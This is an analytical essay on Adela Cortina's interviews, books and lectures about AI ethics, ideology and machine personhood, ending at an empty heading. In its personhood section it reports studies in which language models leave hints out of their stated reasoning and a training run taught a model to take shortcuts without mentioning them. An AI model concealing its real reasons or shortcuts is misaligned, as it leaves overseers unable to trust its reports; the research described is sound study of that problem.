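# Adela Cortina's interviews, columns and lectures on artificial intelligence

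## Who Adela Cortina is and where she has spoken about AI

Adela Cortina is a Spanish moral philosopher, born in Valencia in 1947, who taught ethics and political philosophy at the city's university and is now an emeritus professor there. Spain's Royal Academy of Moral and Political Sciences, founded in 1857, had no female members until she joined it in 2008. She has written more than thirty books, and the best known is probably *Aporofobia* (2017), on the rejection of poor people. Since the late 2010s she has talked and written about artificial intelligence, mostly for people outside the field, and in October 2024 she published a book on it, *¿Ética o ideología de la inteligencia artificial?* ("Ethics or ideology of artificial intelligence?"). Pascual (2024), who interviewed her for the newspaper El País the week it came out, reports that she had never imagined writing a book on AI.

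Cortina wrote about how people with different moral convictions could live together before she turned to AI. *Solemne investidura com a doctora honoris causa de la professora Adela Cortina* (Martínez and Cortina, 2022), the speeches from her honorary doctorate at the University of Barcelona, places her first books in the years after Spain's transition to democracy, when a country that had lived under one official moral code had to make room for several. *Ética mínima* (1986) proposed a minimum set of values that everybody could accept, leaving each person free to add a fuller idea of the good life.

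### The ideas she brings to AI

To decide which values belong to the floor, Cortina uses discourse ethics, which she takes from the German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas. It holds that a norm is valid if all those affected could accept it in free and equal argument. A vote does not settle the matter, and a norm that every party has signed may still fail if some of them signed under threat or on false information. Everyone affected must be considered. Cortina calls each of them a valid interlocutor, someone whose reasons others must hear and whom others can ask for reasons in turn. In *Los desafíos éticos del transhumanismo*, Cortina (2022) also holds that we become persons by recognising one another in this way.

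In *Ética de la inteligencia artificial*, Cortina (2019) uses a case from the American writer Cathy O'Neil to show what discourse ethics requires of an algorithm. In 2007 the mayor of Washington, D.C. wanted to improve the city's failing schools. Michelle Rhee, who ran them, introduced a scoring tool called IMPACT and dismissed the teachers who scored too low. One of them was Sarah Wysocki, whose head, pupils and pupils' parents all valued her highly. Half of her rating depended on language and mathematics scores, and she did very poorly on that half. She asked how the score had been calculated but got no answer, because the consultancy behind the model had subcontracted the analysis. In discourse ethics, it hardly matters whether the score was accurate, because Wysocki lost her job under a rule and nobody could give her a reason that she might have accepted or disputed.

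Cortina calls her own, warmer version of the theory *ethica cordis*, an ethics of the heart. In *En el siglo XXI es inadmisible* (2026), an interview with the Spanish magazine Ethic, she explains that the worth of persons is the reason to cooperate, but that it moves people to act only if they perceive it. This is why she prefers compassion to empathy, which an executioner may use to find out where the victim will hurt most. Jesús Conill, a Valencia philosopher, has applied this version to AI, to help distinguish public reason from mere public opinion. It also sets a stricter condition for any machine that might one day take part in the conversation, since the machine would have to feel the pull of a reason as well as state it.

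All this rests on a distinction between two uses of reason. People use instrumental reason to work out the means to a goal, but it cannot determine which goals are worth having. They use communicative reason when they try to reach understanding with one another as subjects. The Frankfurt School, the circle of German social theorists from which Habermas came, complained in the twentieth century that instrumental reason had triumphed. Cortina updates the complaint in the subtitle of her book, "the eclipse of communicative reason in a technologised society".

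In the opening chapter of *¿Ética o ideología de la inteligencia artificial?*, Cortina (2024) writes mostly of "strategic" reason, meaning the manipulation of language to gain an advantage over other people. Her example, which is unrelated to AI, is the more than $780 million that the American broadcaster Fox paid for its lies about the voting-machine company Dominion. The eclipse in the book's subtitle therefore refers to people losing the habit of truthful talk just as AI multiplies the channels for it.

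Cortina also takes from Apel and Habermas the claim that three interests drive the search for knowledge. One of them, the technical interest, aims at control over the world and ourselves, and separates a subject from the object it wants to know objectively. AI belongs to this technical kind of knowledge, and Cortina welcomes programs that, for example, search a large store of records for a pattern and then propose a diagnosis from a patient's symptoms.

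The practical interest aims at mutual understanding between subjects. Cortina's AI example is the question of who should govern the technology across borders, which no amount of data will settle. In *¿Inteligencia artificial comunicativa?*, Cortina (2026) observes that many authors recommend a deliberative democracy under the United Nations, in which citizens take part, advised by experts. She adds that none of these proposals includes an AI among those who deliberate.

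The emancipatory interest is an interest in a society free of ideologies, meaning distorted pictures of reality that people keep up because they serve someone's aims. It raises the question of whether AI meets people's needs or whether its makers use it to shape those needs to suit the products they want to promote. Cortina thinks the second is increasingly the case.

She has not always ranked the three in the same way. In October 2024 she told Pascual that emancipation follows when the practical interest governs the technical one. In the 2026 lecture, emancipatory knowledge orients the other two. This may be only a matter of emphasis, but it shifts final authority from moral agreement to the critic of ideologies.

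Cortina argues that objective knowledge depends on practical knowledge, against the positivist view that only technical knowledge counts as knowledge because only it can be tested against experience. Researchers cannot establish a fact together unless they already understand one another and can exchange reasons, and she holds that the two abilities evolved together in humans. This seems a good argument against dismissing practical knowledge, but it does not show that practical questions have answers everyone affected could accept, which discourse ethics also requires.

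### Columns and lectures before the book

Her earliest statements concern digital technology in general. In an El País column on digital citizenship, written in 2017 or 2018 judging by the European figures it cites, she wrote that moral reason must go ahead of technical reason. She also asked for respect for the dignity of persons, "human or transhuman", which is slightly at odds with what she has said since.

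A second El País column, "Personas electrónicas", discussed a 2016 proposal in the European Parliament to give advanced robots a legal status. Cortina (2025) refers to the column in *¿Pueden ser personas los sistemas inteligentes?*, so it appeared between May 2016 and February 2025.

On 7 May 2019 Cortina gave her fellow academicians the lecture that contains the Wysocki case. She opened with the story of Michihito Matsuda, an android that two men from the technology business had put forward in an April 2018 election in a Tokyo district of more than 150,000 inhabitants. The android ran on a promise to end corruption and finished third with 4,013 votes. Cortina argued that a politician consulting an intelligent system is entirely different from a town handing its government over to one, a distinction she has continued to make in her public statements.

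Cortina next spoke at a seminar for UNIR, a Spanish online university, in a series called "Thinking the twenty-first century". UNIR's programme, *Ética para máquinas*, lists a small group of specialists in the room, others on Zoom, and the sociologist Emilio Lamo de Espinosa as moderator. It gives the date as 24 January but no year. The year is almost certainly 2024, because that date and those of the three later sessions on the programme all fall on Wednesdays in 2024, and because the discussion covered generative AI. Her main point was again that AI should be a tool for people and not a substitute for them. She wanted to deal with lost jobs through politics rather than by halting the technology.

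UNIR recorded the session, but the readily available account of its content is Video Highlight's *Adela Cortina analiza la ética en torno a las tecnologías*, a machine summary in English. It is good enough for the general content of the talk but not for her wording, and because it calls everybody "the speaker", readers can't always use it to tell her views from the moderator's.

### From the book to the Cartagena lecture

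Paidós' publisher's sheet for *¿Ética o ideología de la inteligencia artificial?* dates the book to 9 October 2024 and presents it as a warning about democracy as much as about machines. The table of contents supports this description, as three of the twelve chapters, more than a quarter of the text, deal with public debate, dogmatism and plain language.

The El País interview followed on 11 October, for a general readership. Pascual reports that she said a technology that affects all of humanity must benefit all of humanity, and that algorithms must not replace teachers, judges or doctors. The Brazilian institute IHU republished the interview in Portuguese four days later. English quotations taken from that version have been translated twice.

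On 31 January 2025, Ethic published a text by Cortina introducing the book. Cortina (2025) begins *¿Ética o ideología de la inteligencia artificial?* with those who fear AI and those who expect wonders of it, and points out that both groups demanded an ethics for it.

Cortina spoke at the Academy again on 25 February 2025, arguing that intelligent systems cannot be persons. The printed version, Cortina (2026), is in volume 102 of the Academy's *Anales* and confirms the date. It repeats whole paragraphs from the first chapter of the book, including a long discussion of H. G. Wells's *The Island of Doctor Moreau*. Cortina reuses her own prose freely, so a sentence that appears in three places may have been written only once. Readers can learn more about her thinking from what she changes than from what she repeats.

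The essay "¿Deshumanizarse en la era de la IA?" ("Becoming dehumanised in the age of AI?") also dates from 2025 and appeared in the magazine Revista de Occidente. Cortina cites it the following year to support the worry that people who take advice from ChatGPT, OpenAI's conversational program, may let their ties with other people weaken.

That citation comes in the Academy lecture of 3 February 2026, on whether communicative AI exists. Cortina said it does not, and gave the fullest account so far of the two kinds of reason and the three interests. She must have revised the posted text after delivering the lecture, because one note refers to *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, which came out in May 2026. The revised text still puts the launch of ChatGPT in November 2021, a year too early.

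The Ethic interview is mostly about peace, poverty and education, with AI as a side issue. A Spanish website reposted it on 15 April 2026 with a link to the original. When asked about social networks, Cortina used the researcher Ronald Deibert's phrase "toxic addictive machines", said that the platforms exist to extract users' data, and referred readers to her AI book for more.

Two later talks are public only through press reports. One is her speech at Ethic's fifteenth anniversary, which Peñas (2026) covers in *La política no es una cuestión de salvación, sino de justicia*, published on 7 September. The speech was about defending liberal democracy and the rule of law against the American MAGA movement and Chinese communism.

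The other talk was on 29 October 2026 in Cartagena, where she opened a conference on ethics in the university, held by the city's polytechnic (UPCT) and the University of Murcia. The polytechnic's press text, *Adela Cortina, en la I Jornada de Ética en la Universidad* (2026), quotes her as saying that AI cannot define the ends worth pursuing "because it is not intelligent".

A second report, Nova Ciencia's *Conferencia de Adela Cortina sobre la IA en la UPCT* (2026), is probably not independent confirmation, because its summary repeats the polytechnic's opening sentence almost word for word. Its headline also puts quotation marks around a remark about the great questions of humanity that is only paraphrased in the press text. The short quotation about intelligence is therefore the most reliable record of what she said that morning, though it comes from a single press office.

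## Ethics or ideology: her charge against the promises made for AI

When Pascual asked in October 2024 whether the debate about AI had become ideological, Cortina gave the example of Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist at Google, who predicts a date for the end of death. She called this ideology in the traditional sense of the word and said it was extremely dangerous to lie to people by telling them that AI will solve everything.

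Her answer compresses an argument that Cortina had set out at length in May 2019, at a conference on transhumanism at Comillas university in Madrid. Transhumanists want to transform human beings substantially by applying technology to them directly, and the boldest expect people to merge with machines or move their minds into them. Put in order, her argument against them has five steps:

1. Some promises misdescribe reality. Medicine can postpone death and machines can excel at particular tasks, but nobody has evidence that immortality, perpetual health or superintelligence is on the way.
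2. The people who make these promises present them as science.
3. The public believes them because it trusts science.
4. The promises bring in investment, prestige and power, and their makers keep them up for that reason.
5. A distorted picture that people keep up for such reasons is ideology.

Cortina takes the first two steps from Kant. He worried about questions such as whether the world has a first cause, which reason can argue either way because no experience could settle them. Her example is Newton, who went beyond possible experience when he brought in God to explain space. She says that such a claim may be true or false but is not scientific, and that anyone who keeps asserting it as science is protecting it from criticism.

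The later steps come from Habermas, who argued in a 1968 essay that science and technology had come to justify domination as well as produce goods. Cortina names the drug industry and the big platforms as the interests at work in transhumanism. In her Academy lecture of February 2026, she made the same charge against those who promise general AI, meaning AI that is competent in any task or context. She said they make this promise without enough scientific basis and out of a desire for economic and political power.

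### Kurzweil's date, and what the charge has to prove

She gave Pascual the year 2048. In the 2019 talk, she said Kurzweil predicted the "technological singularity", the moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence, for 2045, and she attributed the prediction of the "death of death" in 2045 to José Luis Cordeiro and David Wood. Kurzweil's own book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) also gives 2045 for the singularity. So 2048 looks like a slip, though the newspaper or the Portuguese translator could as easily have made it as Cortina. It does little harm to her argument, but she should quote forecasts correctly when she complains that they are careless.

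The date is a problem for Cortina's argument because a forecast that anyone alive in 2046 can check is not beyond possible experience. Strict immortality can't be confirmed, since a person who has lived any finite number of years could still die, but the arrival of superintelligence can. Kant's questions are therefore a poor model for most of what Kurzweil says. In the same talk, Cortina also uses a looser test borrowed from medicine, asking whether a claim is "evidence-based". This test works better, and it means that the verdict can change when new evidence comes in.

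Some evidence on longer life has come in. Antonio Diéguez, the Spanish philosopher from whom Cortina takes her definition of transhumanism, told the magazine Telos (2025) that there are very serious studies on lengthening life and rejuvenating people. Researchers have had results in animals, including mice, but only modest ones in human trials. None of this comes close to abolishing death, and Cortina accepted in 2019 that medicine could prolong life. Diéguez also mentions Altos Labs, a Californian company with billions of dollars to spend on the problem. Investors fund both serious research and fantasies, so the money behind a promise doesn't show which of the two it is.

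Her charge is harder to sustain against forecasts of general AI. She listed general AI among the unscientific leaps in 2019, but AI systems can do far more now, so more evidence supports such forecasts, whether or not it is sufficient.

If Cortina were arguing that the promises made for AI are false because somebody gains from them, her argument would fail. A company that sells a vaccine profits from telling people that it works, but the vaccine may still work.

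Her 2019 text allows a reply, because she first asks whether a claim has scientific support, and asks whose interests it serves only if it has none. She then uses the motive only to explain why people keep repeating something they can't support, and never says that the claim must be false. In the first chapter of the book, Cortina writes that the opposite of truth is error and the opposite of truthfulness is the lie, and she faults the enthusiasts for not being truthful about how much they know. She still allows them to sketch a whole future as a guiding idea, starting from the advances they already have, provided they don't present it as established fact.

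This seems to me a sound reply to the objection about motives, but it leaves her with two things to prove. A liar doesn't believe what he tells others, and nothing she cites suggests that Kurzweil doubts his own forecasts. He could be sincere and still spread ideology in her sense, so "lie" is the wrong word for him. She also hasn't proved the fourth step. In 2019 she asked whether the promise of superintelligence was a lure for funding, prestige and power, and the publisher's sheet for her book also puts the accusation as a question. Answering it would take evidence such as a company's private forecast that was much more cautious than its public one, and she offers no such case.

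The third step, that people take the promises seriously because they carry the authority of science, is plausible, but the Spanish press was publishing a good deal of alarm along with the promises. González-Arias and López-García (2024), in *El tecnopesimismo en la prensa escrita española en el debate público*, collected 912 articles that twelve newspapers published between 23 April and 23 May 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out. Using software and then checking by hand, they picked out 344 quotations about ethics. The two most common themes were the risk that AI might destroy humanity and the need for ethical standards, each with 11.5% of the quotations. Potential benefits had 5.6%. A search for passages about ethics will miss many cheerful articles about new products, so the coverage as a whole was probably less gloomy.

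### From two camps to three

In 2024 Cortina described two camps of opinion on AI. Those who feared AI thought it would be the source of all evils, while the enthusiasts, transhumanists among them, thought it would bring a perfectly happy world. By February 2026 she distinguished three attitudes. The catastrophists hold that AI is the worst thing that has ever happened to humanity. The enthusiasts promise a paradise without death, illness or ageing very soon. The prudent ask for a local and global ethics that would make the most of AI for all human beings and for nature.

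The prudent are not an entirely new group. In the text with which Cortina introduced the book, the demand for an ethics came partly from the fearful. Their "frankenphobia", as she calls it after Frankenstein's monster, made them want protection from machines, but they also wanted the great benefits that machines can bring as instruments. In the 2026 scheme these people would count as prudent. Cortina has in effect split the fearful into moderates, who get this better name, and catastrophists, who are only afraid. She also calls her own position prudent, which makes it hard to disagree with her without sounding reckless.

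Cortina offers no direct argument against the catastrophists. In the lecture, she lists the three attitudes, asks how one should choose among them, and then turns to Kate Crawford. Crawford, who wrote *Atlas of AI*, maintains that AI is neither artificial nor intelligent and calls it a certificate of power. Cortina says that AI is artificial, because the labour and energy that go into building a system don't make the system itself a material thing. She accepts the remark about power. But Crawford is writing about workers, resources and those who profit from them, which is a different worry from losing control of AI.

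In 2019 Cortina was much closer to that worry. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, had recommended building human values into superintelligent machines before they became independent of us. She doubted that those values would last. If such machines learned on their own, they would propose their own values, and people could do little to keep them attached to justice or compassion. She recalled Ludwig Feuerbach, the nineteenth-century critic of religion, who said that poor people create a rich God, and she asked why these rich new beings should respect their makers. She concluded that it can never be a duty to build societies that are enigmatic and irreversible. Anyone who believes that superintelligence is possible can adopt her whole argument. She is calmer than the catastrophists because she doesn't believe it is possible. Her calm therefore depends on the same empirical question as her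 charge of ideology.

Other members of the Academy have addressed the matter more directly. Three weeks after her lecture, Juan Arana (2026) spoke there about the fear that a technology that is docile today may turn hostile as people give it more power, and examined the safeguards that leading experts recommend.

In autumn 2026 some people were saying that alarm about AI could be an ideology too. Villarreal (2026), in *Distracción, ‘marketing’ y cero responsabilidades*, published in Ethic on 23 September, presents experts who see distraction, marketing and an escape from responsibility behind the panic over AI. They apply to alarm the charge that Cortina makes against AI's promises. A company that describes its product as almost too dangerous to exist is also telling investors how powerful it is. González-Arias and López-García lend the idea some support, since they found that the big technology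 companies were leading voices in a debate where destruction was a top theme.

The charge fits badly, however, when a researcher warns the public about her own employer's product, because the warning goes against the interest that is supposed to explain it. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer with whom Arana begins his lecture, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers. A company may be able to turn even a sincere warning into publicity, and the person who gives it may be mistaken. But showing the mistake requires evidence about the machines, and calling the warning "ideology" does not provide any.

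### The principles she asks for instead

Cortina told Pascual that a society needs an ethics to be free of ideologies. She named four basic principles, which are the standard four of medical ethics: non-maleficence (do no harm), beneficence (do good), autonomy and justice. For AI she added traceability (people can follow how a system reached its result), explainability and accountability, though she admits that explainability is complicated with algorithms. She also wants precaution, which she credits Europeans with having shown.

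The book groups the principles differently. Martínez-Villa (2026), in *Reseña*, a review for a Mexican journal of information studies, lists five: beneficence, autonomy together with dignity, explainability together with accountability, doing no harm, and promoting a just world. In the 2026 lecture, Cortina adds sustainability, as a duty to strengthen the sustainability of nature. The phrase "just sustainability" already appears in the text introducing the book, but in the lecture sustainability is a principle in its own right, among what she calls the indispensable features of a global ethics.

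Hardly anyone would reject the principles on this list, but they can conflict. If a hospital waits two more years to use a diagnostic program out of caution, some patients may die of diseases the program would have caught. Cortina doesn't rank the principles in the interview or the lecture, and she told Pascual that it isn't simple to decide how far research should go. Discourse ethics would leave such conflicts to the people affected. It would also need people willing to listen, which may be why she asked her audience in Cartagena in October 2026 to "raise the moral level" and to remember the virtues as well as the ethics of duty, as *Adela Cortina, en la I Jornada de Ética en la Universidad* reports.

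### Europe, the companies and the United Nations

When Pascual asked Cortina whether there was good legislation on AI, she named no law. She said that people often call Europeans too fond of rules, but that she sees nothing wrong with caution when human lives are at stake, so long as it doesn't stop research. The book has a chapter on the subject, with sections on the "Brussels effect" (companies elsewhere adopting European rules) and Europe's competitive advantage, but also on the opportunity cost "in a race without compassion". According to Martínez-Villa, she thinks that European law leads the field and that the market and global pressures make ethics necessary too. Her loyalty to Europe is older than her interest in AI. In the early column on digital citizenship, which the website Almudí has reposted, she called the Union "a humanising voice", despite its limitations, in a world disordered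 by China, Russia and the United States of the day.

In the same column, she wrote that nobody can predict the course of technology, but people can decide in advance what kind of world they want it for. In 2026 she put this as a question, "AI, for what and for whom?" She thinks people should ask who loses as well as the lawyers' old question, who benefits. In answering for AI, she speaks of supervisors on starvation wages, the plunder of the planet and a widening gap between those who have access to the technology and those who don't. Earlier in the lecture she had called "technocolonialism" a very unsuitable word, yet here she says that making AI means colonising the less developed countries once again. She wants AI to serve human rights and the United Nations' development goals, beginning with hunger and extreme poverty.

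Cortina told Pascual that if AI is in the hands of companies seeking economic power or countries seeking geopolitical power, there is no guarantee that they will use it well. She is therefore sympathetic to deliberation led by the United Nations. She thinks the people affected by the technology should choose its direction, rather than a small group of powerful firms.

But the United Nations is an organisation of states, including the ones Cortina distrusts, and "those affected" by AI means more or less everybody. She doesn't say who would speak for them or what would happen if they failed to agree. According to Martínez-Villa's summary of the book, Cortina treats democratic cosmopolitanism, in which countries become democratic one by one until the whole world is, as a guiding idea in Kant's sense and denies that it is a utopia. This may be a partial answer, and it is reasonable, although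 she makes the same allowance for the transhumanists, also on the condition that nobody mistakes the idea for a plan with a timetable.

Jesús Conill Sancho (2023) describes a further obstacle in *Ética discursiva e inteligencia artificial*. He writes that the audiences of mass communication are spectators and consumers who don't really use public reason, which requires citizens to offer and answer objections. Constant connection and the conversion of life into data make this worse, as does the "spiral of silence", in which people who think they are in a minority keep quiet. If he is right, a world assembly on AI would need citizens who can offer and answer objections, but would have to draw them from a public that is out of practice.

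### Platforms, schools and an AI tutor

Cortina told Pascual that the platforms want people to spend a lot of time on them so that they can collect data, and that in the process they make teaching superficial and people less autonomous. In the early column she drew on the American writer Nicholas Carr, who found that he could no longer get through a long book. Carr fears that Google is reorganising mental work for maximum speed, as the engineer Frederick Taylor did with factory work. Cortina thinks the loss of autonomy is bad for democracy, which needs people who can govern their own lives.

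Cortina ends the book with education, which she calls the key to our societies. For her, the central theme in education is justice, since many people have no access to the new tools and inequality is growing because of it. She also wants schools to form critical, mature citizens who act on their own convictions, and she borrows Kant's image of the baby walker, which holds a child up but keeps it from learning to walk alone. She contrasts this aim with China, where, she says, people are keen to bring AI into schools because they think that teaching about yesterday means losing tomorrow.

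Martínez-Villa's review is almost entirely favourable, but he adds that a person must be active as well as truthful to communicate. He describes an "interface paradox" in which people understand a technology less as it becomes more user-friendly. This complicates Cortina's picture a little, because a tool can weaken its users just by being convenient, without competing for their attention. She partly recognises this when she tells Pascual that people like comfort and are tempted to adopt a ready-made result.

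Suppose a school is thinking of buying an AI tutor, a program that sets each pupil exercises and explains mistakes. The test of beneficence is whether pupils learn more with it, and the test of autonomy is whether they can still do the work without it. The answers may well differ, as with the baby walker. Non-maleficence covers what the company does with the children's data and whether it has designed the program to keep them on it longer than they need. Justice could favour the purchase, because a family that can't pay for private lessons gains most from a cheap tutor, provided the child also has a computer and a quiet room at home.

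If the program recommends a lower set for a pupil, traceability and explainability require a reason that her parents can understand and dispute. The Washington teacher Sarah Wysocki never got such a reason for her score. Accountability means that a named teacher makes the decision, and Cortina rules out replacing the teacher in any case. Precaution would suggest trying the tutor in two or three classes for a year, and sustainability would mean taking its energy use into account. The sales pitch should be examined in the same way as Kurzweil's forecast. If the company promises that its tutor will close the gap between rich and poor pupils by 2030, the school can ask what trials support this, and with which children.

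All this gives the school a good list of questions but no way to decide what to do if the tutor raises marks and weakens pupils' independence. Cortina's discourse ethics would have teachers, parents and pupils settle that together. But the pupils are the most affected, and a seven-year-old can't yet give reasons and respond to them as an adult can, so for now someone else has to judge how much help is good for her.

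## Autonomy and responsibility: why she denies that machines can be persons

In May 2016 the Legal Affairs Committee of the European Parliament proposed a new legal status for the most advanced autonomous robots. They would count as "electronic persons", with their own rights and obligations, including an obligation to make good any damage they caused. Parliament put the idea into a resolution in February 2017, but it never became law.

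Rius (2018) reported in the newspaper La Vanguardia that more than 200 experts from 14 European countries had written to Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, to oppose it. One worry was that the status would let manufacturers escape the consequences of what their machines did.

Cortina was glad that the proposal failed, but she thinks the experts argued badly. She goes through their reasons in her Academy lecture of February 2025. They wrote that robots must serve humanity. She replies that this would not hold if some robots were autonomous, because those robots would also have a right to be served by all beings that are not autonomous. The experts also wrote that science fiction and a sensationalist press had led people to overrate what robots can do. She agrees, and adds that sensationalism is profitable because it holds users' attention.

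She mainly objects to their claim that robots can't be persons because they would then have human rights, such as the rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, which the existing declarations give only to human beings. Cortina replies that if robots were persons, they would have these rights, and the right response would be to extend the declarations or write new ones. The claim therefore gives no reason to deny that robots are persons. She is surely right. A slave owner could have used the same reasoning to deny that the people he owned were persons, on the grounds that persons have a right to wages.

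The experts also rejected the comparison with companies, which are persons in law, arguing that a company always has human beings behind it. Cortina does not discuss this argument. *De la persona a la personalidad algorítmica* (González Granado, 2020), a notary's book on legal personality for AI, includes the comparison among the arguments for and against. It matters here because companies have legal personality even though nobody thinks they have dignity. Parliament wanted a way to pay for damage, and a legislature could create one without taking a position on the moral worth of robots.

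Cortina answers that the word "person" confuses people and that the law should begin by using its terms properly. She adds that robots own nothing, so any claim for damages would end up with their owners, and notes that the experts recommended insurance. These are good practical objections, but the argument she cares about most concerns persons in the moral sense.

### The argument from dignity

Put in premises, her argument runs as follows:

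1. A being has ontological and ethical autonomy if it can set its own ends and act on laws that it could will for everyone.
2. Beings that are capable of this autonomy, and only they, have dignity. They have no price, and nothing can replace them as one coin replaces another.
3. Only beings with dignity are persons in the moral sense.
4. Machines have functional autonomy and nothing more. They act as if they were autonomous.
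5. So machines are not persons.

The link between autonomy and dignity comes from Kant. Cortina admits that nobody can verify dignity or find rights by observation, and she quotes Alasdair MacIntyre, who compared belief in human rights to belief in witches and unicorns. People recognise dignity in one another, she says, because they can act on more than self-interest.

The word "only" raises a problem for her. A newborn baby can't set ends or legislate for everyone, and someone with advanced dementia may no longer be able to. A follower of Kant can reply that both belong to humanity, which is capable of morality even if they are not. But then the argument depends partly on belonging to a kind, not just on autonomy, and an advocate for machines may ask why the kind should count. This question comes up again below in the discussion of Mo Gawdat.

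Most of the dispute is about whether machines have only functional autonomy. Cortina attributes the dispute to people confusing autonomy with independence from an operator. Once an engineer has programmed a driverless car, it runs without constant handling. People call this autonomy, but she prefers to call it "external independence". In her 2019 lecture, she explained the difference using Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Asimov's fictional engineers print the laws into a robot's brain, so the robot follows laws that somebody else made. It is therefore heteronomous, the opposite of autonomous, however long it runs by itself.

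Today's systems fit that picture less neatly, because they learn much of their behaviour from data rather than following rules someone wrote. Cortina discusses Ian McEwan's novel *Machines Like Me*, in which a man called Charlie buys a robot and has to set its character with the help of a 470-page manual. Children, by contrast, are born with whatever the natural lottery gives them. But this difference in who did the shaping can't make one free and the other not, because people don't choose their genes or upbringing either. Cortina's distinction has to rest on what each can do afterwards, and she does say that people can reflect on their moral reasons, change them and justify them.

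She also holds that people can ask which goals are worth pursuing. In 2019 she said that intelligent systems cannot decide what ought to be done. The headline of *Adela Cortina, en la I Jornada de Ética en la Universidad* attributes the same claim to her in October 2026, so she still held this premise after seven years of progress in AI.

### Doctor Moreau and the moral sense

Cortina uses H. G. Wells's *The Island of Doctor Moreau* to argue that engineers couldn't simply build the missing capacity. Moreau cuts animals into human shape and tries to give them human minds. Every day, a "Sayer of the Law" recites rules of human conduct to them and then asks, "Are we not Men?" The experiment fails. Cortina suggests that the creatures could hear the words of the law but had nothing in them that could respond to it.

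The Beast Folk in H. G. Wells's *The Island of Doctor Moreau* lack the predispositions Kant listed: moral feeling, conscience, love of one's neighbour and respect for oneself. Kant argued that nobody can have a duty to acquire these, because someone without them would not perceive any duty. Cortina likens them to antennae and calls them the natural base of morality, whereas the moral law is its foundation. On this view, programmers who insert moral values into a machine are in the position of the Sayer of the Law, who recites the rules to the Beast Folk.

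The Moreau story is a good illustration, but Wells decided how it would end, so it can't serve as evidence. Moreau's creatures also had flesh and could feel pain, so their failure doesn't show that machines fall short because they lack a body. Kant himself thought that the moral law holds for all rational beings, human or not, and Cortina adds the requirement of a biological body. She also cites Darwin, who regarded the moral sense as the most important difference between humans and other animals. But Darwin didn't think a conscience required a human body. In the same book, he wrote that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire one once its intellect had developed as far as ours.

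### Danaher's objection and the participant's reply

Cortina doubts that a person could have a loving relationship with a sophisticated AI, since love requires a free choice and engineers would have programmed the machine to love. She discusses the case of Zheng Jiajia, a Chinese engineer who in 2017 married a robot he had built. The robot could recognise some Chinese characters and speak a few simple phrases. She takes the story from a 2020 essay on sexuality by the philosopher John Danaher, who asks whether such a relationship is possible.

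Danaher thinks it is possible. According to Cortina, he recommends methodological behaviourism. A robot lover acts as if it had feelings, and we can't directly check whether it does, but we can't directly check this in other people either. We infer that other people have minds from what they do and say, so he argues that we should be willing to infer the same about a machine from the same evidence.

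This is a strong objection because it applies her own "as if" to people. If we only ever observe others acting as if they were autonomous, "functional autonomy" describes the people we meet as well as the machines.

Cortina replies that Danaher has described only one of the two ways we deal with other people. An observer speaks in the third person and explains what someone does. A participant speaks in the first person, asks others for their reasons and gives reasons in return. If a friend misses dinner, an observer could use evidence about her habits to predict whether it will happen again. A participant asks her why she didn't come, which treats her as someone who could have come and who owes an explanation. For Cortina, such exchanges reveal our awareness of freedom and responsibility.

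She also agrees with Habermas that the observer's perspective depends on the participant's, just as objective knowledge depends on mutual understanding. So a behaviourist who publishes an argument and expects an answer is no longer acting as a behaviourist. This seems right, and it explains why we don't normally infer that our friends have minds the way we infer that a battery is flat.

It leaves open who the participants are, though. In the lecture, Cortina says that AI systems cannot communicate against a background shared between subjects. A year later, in *¿Inteligencia artificial comunicativa?*, she writes that machines would have to adopt the language of the first person and that they can't, because they are not ontologically autonomous. But the argument was supposed to establish that they lack autonomy. Perhaps she means only to explain a failure that everybody can already see, but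 then the failure has to be observable.

It was easier to deny that Zheng's robot was a person than it is to deny it of a large language model, which says "I", gives reasons, accepts criticism and apologises. Cortina's argument must therefore rest on how a speaker's words relate to their actions. When speakers give a reason for what they did, it should be the reason they acted on, or at least a sincere attempt to find it.

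Researchers can partly test this. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave language models multiple-choice questions, added a hint about the answer, and picked out the cases in which the hint changed the model's choice. In these cases, Anthropic's own model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mentioned the hint in the reasoning it wrote before answering 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

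In October 2026, Google described a related accidental result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, a penalty meant for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model learned to leave shortcuts out of its stated reasons. Shortcuts that it discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

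Both results help Cortina, but less than they might seem to, because people are also bad at reporting their own reasons, and we still regard them as persons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the right, yet none of them gave its position as a reason.

A better defence would be that the shoppers had committed themselves. If a man tells his sister he sold their mother's house because the roof leaked, he has something to lose, because he knows she can hold the lie against him for years if she finds out the roof was sound. It is harder to settle whether a language model has anything to lose than whether it can produce the same sentence, and Cortina's "impossible" is stronger than the evidence on either side supports. Elsewhere in the 2026 lecture, she says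 more carefully that the questions are still under discussion and that the balance tips against consciousness, intention and reciprocity in these models.

### Gawdat's charge of discrimination

Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, has proposed a declaration of rights for all intelligent and autonomous beings. According to Cortina, he argues that it is discrimination to rank human beings and other living things above AIs because AIs run on silicon. She calls him a "peculiar" author, says his wording is imprecise, and suggests that the charge would be "biologicism" as well as speciesism.

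He deserves a fuller answer, because he is right about the principle that a difference in material alone is no reason to give dignity to one being and deny it to another with the same capacities. Cortina ought to accept this, since she told the experts of 2018 that real persons would have to receive rights whatever the declarations say. The history of the law also supports his view. González Granado's section on the law's past failures to recognise human beings as subjects with rights covers slaves, women and enemies.

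Her defence is that discrimination means treating like cases differently, and machines are not like us in the respect that matters. This holds as long as that respect is autonomy. It weakens whenever she appeals directly to biology, as she did when she told Pascual that an intelligence comparable to ours would need a biological body. That may be true, but it is a claim about how minds work, and she would have to support it with evidence. If she treated it as true by definition, she would be doing what Gawdat complains of.

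Cortina notes that other philosophers define personhood more broadly. Martha Nussbaum counts animals that can feel as persons in a broad sense, and David DeGrazia regards great apes and dolphins as borderline persons. So a machine need not be a full person to have some moral claim on us. It would be wrong to torment a machine that could suffer, even if it failed Cortina's test because it couldn't legislate for everyone.

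### Who answers for the harm

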